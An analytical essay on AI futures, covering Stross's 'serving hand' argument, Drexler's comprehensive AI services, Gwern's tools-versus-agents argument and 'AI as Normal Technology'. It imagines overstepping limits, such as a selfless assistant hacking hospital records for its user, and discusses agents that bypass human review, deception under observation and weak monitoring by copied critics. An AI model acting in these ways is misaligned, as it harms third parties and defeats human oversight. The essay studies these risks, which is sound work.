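Stross also described how a machine might be conscious and still have no interests of its own, an idea that came from the Canadian science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder. It is based on a view of consciousness as a process that models the internal states of a body, including the modelling itself. Most people apply this process to themselves. But some people with neurological damage project their sense of identity onto an external object, and others are convinced that they are dead although they know that their body is alive and moving around. These cases suggest that the sense of self is not fixed to the body that produces it.

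If designers could choose where to attach an AI's sense of self, they could centre it on the person the AI looks after. The AI would perceive that person's needs as its own and would have no inner self to compete with them. Stross concluded that it might endanger its user by accident, but was no more likely to do so deliberately than "you or I are to shoot ourselves in the head". He also thought it no more likely to try to make itself more intelligent and acquire different motives than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride off without you.

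Nobody knows how to build this machine, and the theory of consciousness behind it is only one of many. It still makes sense to ask how a machine with such motives would behave.

Unlike a hand, Schroeder's machine has to work out what its owner needs and make plans. Suppose a woman has failing kidneys, her machine treats the illness as its own, and the waiting list for a transplant is two years long. More computing power and better software would help the machine search for a treatment, so it has a reason to improve itself. It could also move her up the list by breaking into the hospital's records, and the patients she overtakes may die. The machine could do this without wanting to be free of her or caring about itself, because it gives no weight to anyone but her.

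The example applies the instrumental convergence thesis to a machine that doesn't value itself and only has a goal that is hard to reach. Stross's remark about the motorcycle rules out a machine that wants independence, but not one that wants a better chance of helping.

A machine that treats a person's needs as its own has to decide what those needs are. Someone who drinks too much may need to stop but want another bottle. A machine that refuses to order the bottle begins to resemble the car that argues about where to go, while one that orders it helps the person harm themselves. People harm themselves often enough, through addiction as well as suicide, that Stross's comparison with shooting ourselves is less comforting than he intended. The exception he allowed, a disaster brought about by people's own "self-destructive impulses", may not be rare.

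Stross used Schroeder's idea in *Rule 34*, a novel published in July 2011. In it, police in a near-future Edinburgh investigate a series of grotesque deaths among spammers. The killer is a spam-suppression program that causes fatal accidents because they are very effective at stopping spam. Although a novel is not evidence about real systems, Stross evidently saw that a machine could kill without any selfish motive, a possibility that the essay's cheerful conclusion leaves out.

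### Computers in the walls

Computer scientists had been working towards responsive surroundings for twenty years. Mark Weiser of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described them in a 1991 *Scientific American* article, "The Computer for the 21st Century", and called the idea ubiquitous computing. He expected a room to contain hundreds of computers, some as small as a sticky note and others as large as a blackboard, all so ordinary that people would stop noticing them. In his example, a woman called Sal is about to wake up when her alarm clock says "coffee?", and she mumbles "yes", one of the two words the clock recognises (the other is "no").

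Weiser thought a computer could be much more useful just by detecting which room it was in, without any artificial intelligence. Stross's safety claim is easy to accept for machines this simple. A clock that offers coffee when it senses movement in the bed has nothing in it that could rebel. But Stross wanted machines that recognise people's motivations. To recognise that Sal is dreading a meeting and might like to put it off, a machine needs a fairly good model of people in general and of Sal in particular, and the same model would help it to manipulate her.

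Weiser also warned that rooms full of linked computers, all able to sense the people near them, could make earlier totalitarian states look like anarchy. The computers would need very little intelligence to pose this danger. Whoever reads their sensors gains power over the people in the room, even if every device works as its designers intended.

Vernor Vinge imagined a similar setting but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Stross's. His 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, "Signs of the Singularity", lists several routes to the Singularity, including one he called Digital Gaia, in which the network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. The network could have this superhuman ability even if each processor in it were a perfectly good servant.

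Simple programs can together produce large effects that none of their owners wanted. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to push the Dow Jones share index down by about 9% that afternoon, and the index recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The programs were buying and selling as their owners had set them to. But a crash is a failure of coordination. A superhuman being in Vinge's sense would have to coordinate its parts well enough to solve problems that people can't, and nobody has seen a network of household devices do this.

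Many home assistants now send their owners' requests to large models in a few companies' data centres, a development that neither picture captures very well. A house may contain a dozen obedient devices that all depend on one model, and a fault in that model can affect millions of houses on the same day. In Stross's terms, the devices are serving hands that share a brain, although the brain need not command anything.

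Schroeder would probably have wanted anyone planning for responsive surroundings to plan for both Vinge's version and Stross's. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, first published on Stross's blog two months after the essay, Schroeder (2011) argued that foresight is less about prediction than about "designing against surprise". This means exploring several futures and distrusting the default one, which everybody assumes will happen.

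### What people pay for

The serving hand has been a good forecast of what most customers want. People use language models largely because they can ask for things in ordinary words and leave a lot unsaid. Companies train the models to be helpful, and none advertises an assistant with competing goals of its own.

A forecast that most customers won't want a machine with goals of its own is not enough for safety, because one developer could still build one. A commenter called Simon distrusted any argument of the form "Nobody will want to build an X" when X sounds really cool. He could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they knew how. If a thousand developers each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of building a machine with its own goals, almost every customer would get a serving hand, but the chance that at least one developer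 built the other kind would be about 63%. With five developers, it would be 0.5%.

Stross's argument is therefore stronger if powerful AI is expensive. Few organisations can afford to train the strongest models, and they all have customers to please. But some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough computers can retrain those models for other purposes. Whether this is dangerous depends on how far the published models lag behind the best ones, and on whether the better models can limit the harm the others do.

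Agents, which Stross's essay doesn't consider, are a bigger problem for his forecast. An agent with no motives of its own can still take hundreds of steps that nobody approves individually. If a shop tells its agent on Friday to make the checkout page faster by Monday, the agent has to find the cause of the delay, get access to the database, test a repair and try something else if the first attempt fails. The shop pays for this persistence because it saves its staff a weekend's work. The shop sets the goal, but the agent chooses the subgoals, which may include some that the shop would have forbidden if it had thought of them.

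So buyers can want a machine that has no motives of its own but still shows a great deal of goal-directed behaviour. By 2026 many of them were using agents, and several incidents had tested how well agents stay within their instructions.

Some customers even pay for traits that Stross expected designers to leave out. Companion apps such as Replika sell conversations with characters that profess affection and can seem hurt. This imitation of feeling doesn't give the app a motive to pursue goals of its own, but it does show that people want more from a machine than efficient service.

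The ethical deterrent has had little chance to work. Stross called questions about the rights of conscious software "huge show-stoppers", but they can deter only people who believe the software might be conscious. Companies built language models on an enormous scale while philosophers were still arguing about how to tell whether software is conscious. The comparison with embryo research is weak because regulators can identify an embryo but have no agreed test for a conscious program.

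### How fast, and who stays involved

Robin Hanson replied in *Stross on Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He called the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument" and thought Stross clearly disliked singularity fans but hadn't shown any real disagreement with them. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful fans would agree that designers would make hand-coded AI solicitous and leave out human failings where they could. That doesn't settle when AI will appear, how fast it will improve, how local that improvement will be, or how quickly the world economy will grow as a result.

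Stross partly accepted this. In a comment quoted under Hanson's post, he said he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen", but was "deathly tired" of enthusiasts who wanted to know exactly when they could upload themselves.

Hanson's criticism is right about pace. AI research is among the work AI companies most want done, so their own demand for willing assistants leads them to build machines that speed it up. An obedient machine can also run the self-improvement loop, and customers' preference for obedience doesn't affect the loop's speed.

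Stross made only one technical argument about pace, in reply to a comment about Moore's law. Stross wrote that chip-makers were close to the limit of shrinking their circuits, and that stacking circuits in layers would cause problems with heat and stop costs from falling. Shrinking circuits did become harder, but this didn't hold back AI overall, because developers got far more computing power by designing specialised chips and spending much more on them, and they also found better algorithms. Kaplan credits the algorithms with most of the recent progress.

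Kyle Munkittrick, who wrote about science and fiction for *Discover* magazine, thought both sides of the 2011 debate had forgotten about people. He proposed a "Cybernetic Singularity", in which people and computers gradually join together until nobody can tell where a person's thinking ends and the computer's begins. His model was Advanced Chess, promoted by the former world champion Garry Kasparov, in which people play with the help of computers. The person was better at strategy and the machine at tactics, so together they beat either alone. Smartphones already served as external memory, and cochlear implants showed that electronics could connect to the nervous system.

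Munkittrick gave two reasons why this would not lead to a hard take-off. The connections would improve step by step, so no one would get far ahead of others with similar equipment. A human being would also remain at the centre, still able to make ethical decisions. Because people could consent to changes in their own minds, nobody would have to create a new conscious being to experiment on, which removes Stross's ethical problem.

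The chess example no longer holds, because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Munkittrick also knew of no computer that could do creative or abstract thinking, but AI has since done a good deal of both in mathematics. People keep this kind of partnership gradual only while they contribute something the machine lacks. Once the machine does better alone, the person slows it down, and a company with competitors has a reason to remove the person.

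Joining people to machines may not prevent a Singularity. In 1993, Vinge included a person closely linked to a computer among the routes to one. Whether having a human involved is reassuring would depend on who that person was.

Like Stross, Munkittrick thought AI for specific, laborious tasks was obviously valuable, while AI that copied what people are naturally good at seemed economically pointless. But employers spend a large part of their money on wages for things people are good at, so they have a strong reason to buy machines that do those things more cheaply. This is also a reason to doubt that serving machines will remain merely helpful surroundings.

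### Whose hand it is

Stross has since applied similar reasoning to language models. oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026) quotes from "On the non-use of AI in my writing process", a blog post in which Stross sees no reason to credit the models with sentience. Stross calls them "word-association mechanisms" with no body and no way to connect the text they process to anything in the world. People see minds in them, Stross argues, because we evolved to look for intentions behind what we notice. If there is lion dung on the ground and the gazelles have stopped coming to the watering hole, it is wise to assume there are lions. Text triggers the same habit, as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum realised in the 1960s after creating ELIZA, a very simple chatbot.

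Stross cited AI's lack of a body in 2011 as a reason to doubt that human-equivalent AI would arrive, and in 2026 as a reason to deny that the AI we have is a person. He may well be right about personhood, but that doesn't determine what a system can do. A chess program, for example, plays to win without wanting to. Some language models also run programs and receive the results, which connects their text at least indirectly to the world outside it.

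In a social media post from around the start of 2025, Stross wrote that "analytical AI", the analysis of large amounts of data, was valuable, but dismissed language models as stochastic parrots, a common insult for systems said to string likely words together without understanding them. The August 2026 post is a little more welcoming. According to Antipov (2026), in *Скальци и Джордж Мартин объявили войну Майкрософт и Гугл*, a Russian news report on the post, Stross would accept a model that read a manuscript, drew up a timeline of its scenes and mapped where each character's name appears. Stross thinks it should work like a spell-checker, finding information and leaving the writing to the writer.

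This is the serving hand on a small scale, with the added condition that the model must run on the author's own computer. Stross warns that a company might train its next model on a novelist's uploaded outline, and that the new model might then reproduce parts of the plot for somebody else. Stross had earlier refused even to open a ChatGPT account, expecting hackers to steal the user database eventually and thinking that being seen using it might ruin a novelist's career. A reply on timboucher.ca called this attitude stupid, arguing that an alien intelligence had landed and that science-fiction writers were uniquely suited to finding out how it worked.

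In the 2011 essay, the machines respond to the people around them, and Schroeder's version has no self apart from its user. A commercial assistant also has to serve the company that runs it. Antipov reports that Stross accuses AI companies of making their services as attractive as possible so they can charge for access later. Suppose a user wants to finish a letter and go to bed, but the company earns more when people stay longer. The assistant can write an excellent letter and then suggest three more things to do. It has done everything the user asked, but the company has still influenced how the user spends the evening.

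The talk *dude you broke the future* (Stross, 2018), which likens corporations to slow AI, criticises science fiction for focusing on the shiny surface of a technology without asking how people will use it or what hidden agenda it serves. Stross's 2011 essay is open to the same criticism, because it discusses whether machines will have motives of their own but says little about their owners' motives.

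Those motives matter most when the owner is a government or an army. In August 1991, a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Soldiers can refuse because they have interests and a conscience of their own. A machine built to Schroeder's design and assigned to their commander would have neither. That would make it safe for its user but more dangerous to everybody else, unless designers also built in limits that the user could not remove, which would make it less purely a serving hand.

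Stross's complaints in 2026 are about machines that serve somebody else. Stross is one of the authors covered by a $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic over books it downloaded from pirate sites to train Claude, and compares the industry to a thief who tries to sell stolen goods back to their owner. Automated programs that collect text from websites also occasionally overload the old server that hosts Stross's blog. These programs have no goals of their own and do what their operators built them to do.

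## Drexler's AI services: superhuman ability without a single superhuman mind

Machines could stay obedient even if progress were explosive, although Stross treated obedience and the absence of explosive progress as a single forecast. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI that becomes superhuman at every task, possibly very fast, while remaining a set of services that people order and use. Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed. Much of it responds to the picture of superintelligence in Bostrom's book.

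Drexler started from how companies make AI, rather than from the idea of a machine that learns, plans and acts in the world as one mind. Engineers develop a system, test it, release a fixed version and sell its use for particular tasks. He called the end point of this process comprehensive AI services, a collection of services that together can do any task, including developing a new service when somebody needs one. The collection as a whole then has general intelligence, and agents are one kind of product it can supply.

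Translation is Drexler's main example of a safe service. A program that translates medical papers and novels would do better with more knowledge of medicine, history and psychology, and it could in principle have more knowledge of the world than any person. Its task would still end once it had translated the text. Trying to acquire computers or avoid being switched off would make it slower and more expensive, so developers who optimised it for quality and low cost would select against such behaviour.

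Drexler gives the same answer to the instrumental convergence thesis. He accepts that a system with an unlimited goal has reasons to gather resources and protect itself, but argues that if a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, it can have a small one with a deadline.

### Designing a hospital

For larger jobs, Drexler sketches a chain of services. If a city wanted a new hospital, a conversation service would ask doctors, patients and the council what they need, and raise things they forgot, such as where the ambulances will turn. A second service would turn the answers into a specification with a budget, a number of beds and the relevant building rules. Competing design services would propose layouts, and simulations would score each one for cost, strength and how quickly staff could evacuate a ward. Other services would search the leading designs for faults. The council would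 then choose from three good designs, knowing the drawbacks of each.

If no existing simulation can predict how infections spread through the hospital's ventilation, a development service builds one from older hospitals' records, tests it and adds it to a shared library for other cities to use. Each service's task ends with its own step, and none has the task of getting the hospital built by any means necessary.

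Drexler would have developers score the design services on how well a design would work if the council chose it. A service scored on how often the council approves its designs would learn to flatter the council and play down the drawbacks. He admits that competition may push vendors towards services scored on approval anyway, much as it rewards news that spreads whether or not it is true.

Curing cancer looks harder to divide up, but Drexler argues that cancer research already consists of thousands of jobs, such as developing a technique, running an experiment or deciding which project to fund. He is answering a warning by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, that a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler adds that the law already requires people to oversee trials on patients, and that AI could help them by predicting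 which parts of a research plan the public would object to. This reply is convincing for a hospital or drug company that regulators are watching, but it relies on other people's defences against anyone who wants to skip the oversight.

### Fast improvement with no self to improve

Drexler argues that AI progress can accelerate without an agent, because AI research is also made up of tasks. As AI advances, people can automate more human tasks, including the ones they still do in AI research. Advances in AI will therefore gradually automate AI research, and each advance will help with the next.

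Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives an example of software speeding up AI research before AI did any of that research itself. Researchers used to work out by hand the mathematics for adjusting each new family of neural networks during training. A program called Theano and its successors automated the job, which let many more people experiment with neural networks. Theano sped up the research that produced later tools without ever improving itself, and Drexler thinks thousands of tools now do the same for one another.

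The equations for a software explosion support Drexler, because they include research effort and software quality but not whether the effort comes from one mind or ten thousand separate programs. If r is above 1, obedient services can take off just as fast as a self-improving agent that does the same amount of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems can't yet design their own successors without human help.

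Drexler thought people could keep control of fast AI development by separating basic research from applications. Research on better algorithms could run quickly with little human guidance, because it produces only components. People would supervise the applications closely, since an application that ignores what they want is badly designed. I find this separation the least secure part of his model, because a fault missed during the lightly supervised research ends up in every application that uses the faulty component.

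### Why buyers might prefer agents

Drexler also claimed that general agents that modify themselves and choose their own course "offer no compelling value", since services could do everything useful that such agents could. The best-known opposing argument is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's earlier proposal that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which suggests routes and leaves the driving to the user.

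Gwern argues that people want AI to do things for them, as a self-driving car does, rather than give them excellent directions to follow. Having a person approve each step also slows the system down, so trading firms let their software trade without that approval and accept the risk. In 2012 faulty software cost one of these firms, Knight Capital, about $440 million in 45 minutes.

Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as quicker. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up. A simple example is a medical trial that adapts to its early results, which can often reach an answer with a fraction of the patients. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always just give advice.

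The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it leaves out the damage the agent's mistakes could do. A buyer might pay for something with firmer limits even knowing that an agent was slightly better.

Gwern's economic argument also doesn't account for part of Drexler's model, because Drexler's services can act. They can drive a car or guide a missile, and he expected competition to lead people to give them any decision where speed is critical. He expected people to keep the strategic choices, where quality matters more than speed. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader short of time can pick one quickly. American nuclear strategy, for instance, took decades to develop but provides for a very fast response.

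How long this division lasts depends on the share of the total time that the human step takes. If a job needs ten hours of machine work and ten hours of human review, dropping the review makes it twice as fast. If AI then becomes a hundred times faster, the machine work takes six minutes, and dropping the review makes the job about a hundred times as fast. So the faster the services get, the more a company can speed up its work by removing the people. A software company with a rival might gain from this, but a council that spends a week choosing a hospital that will take four years to build would save very little of the total time.

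Drexler's report has a good reply to the objection about learning from action. Tesla was then producing about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. A fleet that size gathers more driving experience in a day than one car could in 270 years. Tesla can train a new version of the software on all of that experience, test it and send it to the cars, so no car has to change itself on the road.

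Developments in training have supported Gwern's view. Companies now use reinforcement learning to teach models how long to reason and which programs to run, the kinds of action Gwern expected to make AI more capable. But they still usually train a model and then release a fixed version, as Drexler notes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026). Most of a model's ability may also still come from predicting a huge, fixed body of text, with agency adding fairly little. If so, Drexler's account would better explain most of what the model can do, and Gwern's would better explain only the final improvements.

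*Tools want to become agents* describes how the human decision could be bypassed. Someone who asks a planning tool for the best plan wants it to use every available resource well, and the tool itself is one of the most valuable. The best plan may therefore be one that the tool carries out itself. The owner can refuse, but will often have no good reason to.

### One model instead of thousands

Drexler made one important mistake in expecting engineers to build broad systems out of narrow ones. He saw no compelling advantage in training a single system for tasks as different as driving and conversation. A month after his report, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early general language model. Developers now train one large model on a very wide range of material and then adapt it to particular jobs with little extra work.

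Adapting a general model to many jobs changes the likely pace of automation. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of work, and automating each from scratch costs $10 billion. Industry would probably start with the most profitable, and $90 billion would automate nine. Now suppose that a general model costs $90 billion and adapting it to each kind of work costs $1 billion. The first $90 billion automates nothing, but spending another $100 billion automates all hundred kinds. Without the general model, the same $190 billion would automate only nineteen. In practice the change is less abrupt, because each generation of general models has been useful for more jobs than the last. Still, general models bring AI services closer to a fast take-off than Drexler's picture of narrow systems suggests.

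Few companies can train the leading models, which makes a service economy of this kind easier for governments to supervise but also easier for those companies to dominate. Services that look independent may be versions of the same model. Drexler relied on independent services to check each other's work for safety. Three reviewers that each miss a tenth of all faults will together miss only one in a thousand if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten if they are copies that miss the same faults.

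In July 2023 Drexler revisited the report in light of language models. He thought its abstract model of development still fitted well, because companies were adapting general models to limited roles such as writing code or summarising documents. But he accepted that one system could now contain abilities he had expected to be spread across many. This considerably weakened his argument that general agents would be more complicated to build, and meant they might be easier to develop than he had thought. He was also uneasy about how readily language models imitate people, because a model with no goals of its own can play a character that has dangerous ones. Even so, he expected the main threat to come from harmful or reckless people.

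A harder objection is that dividing the work among many services may still leave the danger concentrated in one of them. Designing the hospital's ventilation needs only a narrow skill, but planning how to end a pandemic might need a service that understands nearly everything. If that service has aims of its own, limiting the other services doesn't solve the alignment problem. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler replies that people can guide the work while AI systems plan and execute it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that several models would propose rival plans, others would criticise them, people would choose, and specialised systems would carry out the pieces within fixed budgets. A planner with harmful aims would have to get its plan past other models assigned to find fault with it. The arrangement is sensible, and human institutions already use it to manage ambitious people.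 But it needs critics that can understand the plan and don't share the planner's faults, which brings back the problem of copies.

Drexler's more recent writing focuses more on where motives come from. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues, much as Stross does, that evolution favored animals that protected themselves, while developers select models for doing tasks well. The 2026 essay calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". It also concedes that deception and misuse remain risks, but describes them as problems of engineering and government that high ability doesn't make inevitable.

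In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt warmly recommends Drexler's work but finds that Drexler says little about when people would want agents anyway, what would happen if only a few companies could build the largest models, and how such a world might go badly wrong.

### Services that work as agents

Jack Clark, in *Import AI 441* (2026), credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter truly powerful AI as many improving services rather than one inscrutable agent. This is a fair description of how companies sell AI, but it is less accurate about how the AI works, because many of the services are now agents, working alone or in large teams.

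A software project from 2026 shows how the two fit together. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, which Jarred Sumner created in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to move it to another language, Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a model that the company had not yet released, so this account of Claude comes from inside the company that makes it.

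According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Sumner divided the work into four streams with 16 copies of Claude in each. The copies rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days, and each change went through two hostile reviews before it was added. At first, none of the new code would compile, meaning the computer couldn't turn it into a working program. Claude then fixed about 1,600 errors in roughly 12 hours.

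The project took 11 days with one engineer supervising. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year, with other development on hold. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per original line of code. Anthropic's own coding product has used the new version since June. The product now starts 10% faster on Linux, but hardly anyone noticed any other change.

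By Drexler's definition, this was a service. A person chose the goal, the task had a clear end, and the old program served as the specification for the new one. The reviews resembled the adversarial checks he recommended. But the workers were agents running on a general model, and they decided for themselves how to do most of the work. The distinction between agents and services is therefore less useful than it looked in 2019. Whether a task has limits matters more than whether an agent does it, and Drexler wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents.

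Human checks also change as the work speeds up. The project's agents produced more than a million lines of Rust. Reading them at one line every two seconds, day and night, would take over three weeks, twice as long as the project took. Sumner could set up the process and test the result, but could not have read all the code. This is less worrying for a translation between programming languages than for a task with nothing to compare against, because people can check the new program's behaviour against the old one's.

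### When a service economy becomes dangerous

A chain of services that designs drugs could design a poison if someone asked for one, and a development service could build the kind of self-directed agent that Drexler wanted to make unnecessary. He thought somebody probably would build such an agent unless others actively prevented it, but he hoped that highly capable security services would exist by then and could contain it. Safety therefore depends largely on whether defenders get strong services before attackers do, and on whether providers refuse dangerous requests.

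A government might also use its services to try to dominate the others. Drexler argues that abundance makes this not worth the risk. Suppose AI could make the world's resources a thousand times larger, and a country that now has half of them values each doubling of its wealth equally. If it cooperates, it keeps half of the larger total. If it tries for 90%, and failure would leave it no richer than today, the attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is above 92%. This calculation leaves out fear, since a country that expects its rival to attack may strike first even if it has no use for more wealth. Drexler accepts that abundance alone doesn't solve this, and proposes inspection arrangements and a large build-up of purely defensive systems.

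Competing companies can remove human checks without any ill will, since dropping a review can look reasonable when the services rarely make mistakes. The people who remain also get worse at checking, just as drivers who always follow satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. Rules that require every company to keep human review would help, because no company would then lose business by doing so.

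Drexler's model gives the least protection against agents with open-ended goals. He singled out agents that simply maximise money as a particularly difficult problem. Demand for them is obvious, which counts against his claim that general agents have little to offer, because an investor who wants a fortune to keep growing doesn't want a service that finishes. The investor could give the agent a limited budget and a new instruction each month, after checking the previous month's results. Agents may still overstep their limits, as several did in 2026, but a monthly review would at least give the investor a chance to notice.

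If renewal becomes automatic, however, the limits no longer constrain the services much. One service finds a profitable market, another designs a product for it, a third sells the product and a fourth puts the profits into the next search. Each has a small task with a deadline, but together they pursue money without end, and the investor may be the only person who can stop them.

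## AI as normal technology: why spread may lag behind invention

Drexler's services would change the world only as fast as people put them to use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, even if AI keeps improving quickly. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species whose growing abilities will determine everyone else's future.

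The essay is now the best-known alternative to forecasts of a sudden take-off. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, calls it "extremely influential". Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, predicted that people would misinterpret the title, and they soon did. Interest in the essay rose in August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, called this strange, because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its progress is fast, so the quality of a new model neither supports nor refutes their view.

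### Four stages with different speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor build on the theory of the diffusion of innovations, which social scientists developed by studying how people take up new practices. They divide the path from an idea to its effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming. The method is the language model, and the product is a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use it to make simple apps for themselves, and in the last stage software becomes extremely personalised.

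Methods can advance quickly, although a lack of computing power can slow them. Progress can also slow because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as when they neglected neural networks for decades. The argument doesn't depend on these limits, because the later stages are slower.

Products have to be reliable as well as capable. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, since better software lets them drive in more places and collect more data, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. Tests can also mislead developers. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its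 inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The old records used for testing included these prescriptions, so the tool was partly detecting what doctors had already worked out.

Even after a product works, people have to learn when to trust it and how to fit it into their day. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads and isn't written down for a model to read.

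Electricity shows why the last stage can take longest. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that the gains hardly appeared in productivity figures for nearly forty years. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand near the shafts. Many owners only replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which saved them little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work. They often needed new buildings for this, and they had to train and manage their workers differently.

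AI may also speed up work that wasn't the bottleneck. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write ten times as many motions, the judge has ten times as much to read and the case ends no sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor think competition in law and scientific research already uses up some of the gains from AI in this way.

### Power, control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because of their tools. AI is another such tool, so the important comparison is between AI on its own and people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, such as chess, which rewards fast calculation. They also make the testable prediction that AI will not do much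 better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess, at more tasks than "AI as Normal Technology" predicted, at least when a computer can check the result. But being better at mathematics doesn't give a system power until somebody connects it to money, machinery or other people.

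"AI as Normal Technology" therefore proposes preventing a loss of control by limiting what AI systems can do, and relying less on alignment. Ordinary engineering offers many ways to do this, such as giving a system access only to the files it needs, stopping it automatically when something looks wrong, and allowing only actions that people can reverse. The paper advises against having a person approve every step, because this would waste most of the benefit and the reviewer would soon approve everything without looking. It predicts that more and more human work will consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it, much as factory workers came to supervise machines.

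Narayanan and Kapoor address the fear that a powerful machine will take instructions too literally by imagining a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down long before anyone gives a similar machine an important job. This is a good answer to that fear, but a weaker one to the fear of a machine that behaves well in small jobs because people are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to catch it. They may be right, but that depends on how good the examination is, and we can't learn that from a theory of how technologies spread.

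"AI as Normal Technology" favours policies that build resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit damage. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the model has no information about whether the email will be used to advertise shoes or steal a password. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the theft whether a person or a model wrote the email. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people and organisations control powerful AI. The paper argues that this would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on the same few models, as most offices depended on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s when computer worms spread through it.

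"AI as Normal Technology" admits that deciding whether to publish a model's weights is difficult. Publishing them gives more defenders access to the model, but would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends starting with measures that help whether or not such a superintelligence emerges, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, and being ready to change other policies.

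Slow diffusion creates a problem for this plan. A hospital has to test new security software, pay for it and train its staff, while a criminal can try a new model the day it comes out. If adoption is slow mainly because of safety rules and organisational habits, attackers will often adopt AI faster than the people they attack.

### Language models compared with markets and bureaucracies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a March 2025 article in *Science* by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, reaches a similar view of AI by a different argument. They come from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, and compare large models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use knowledge that others have gathered. A baker who sees the price of flour rise learns that flour is scarce without knowing about a drought abroad.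 A tax office sorts millions of different lives into a few categories to deal with them. A language model condenses a huge amount of writing into something that anyone can ask questions of.

Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, compares such summaries to a "lossy JPG", a compressed image that is useful despite losing some detail. If the comparison is right, people should ask who chose an AI's categories and whom they fit badly, as they would with a bureaucracy. They should also ask who controls access. Farrell and the political scientist Abraham Newman have described how the United States used SWIFT, the messaging system behind international bank payments, to pressure other countries. A government could do something similar with AI models if foreign offices came to depend on them.

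The comparison works less well for agents. Unlike a price, an agent can try another way into a database when the first one fails. The training data also contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to summarize. Farrell and his co-authors can partly answer this, since a market price also reflects more than any single trader knows, but markets don't carry out long projects for one customer.

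### How much growth to expect

Even a very useful tool may barely show in growth figures. Suppose AI lets people produce 30% more in tasks that make up 20% of all work. Total output then rises by 30% of 20%, which is 6%. It rises only once, unless the tool improves or spreads to other tasks. If employers take ten years to adopt it, growth is about 0.6 percentage points a year higher during those years and then returns to normal. (The 6% is slightly generous. If a firm needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, the AI-assisted part shrinks from 20 hours in every hundred to about 15, and output per hour rises by just under 5%.)

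A better tool for the same tasks can raise output only so far, because the rest of the work becomes the bottleneck. Even if AI did a fifth of the work instantly, output per hour would rise by at most 25%. Much faster growth requires AI to take over more of the work. If it did 60% of all work ten times as fast, output per hour would more than double. Over ten years, that would be growth of about 8% a year. Over three years, it would be almost 30% a year, which would meet Paul Christiano's definition of a take-off if it happened worldwide.

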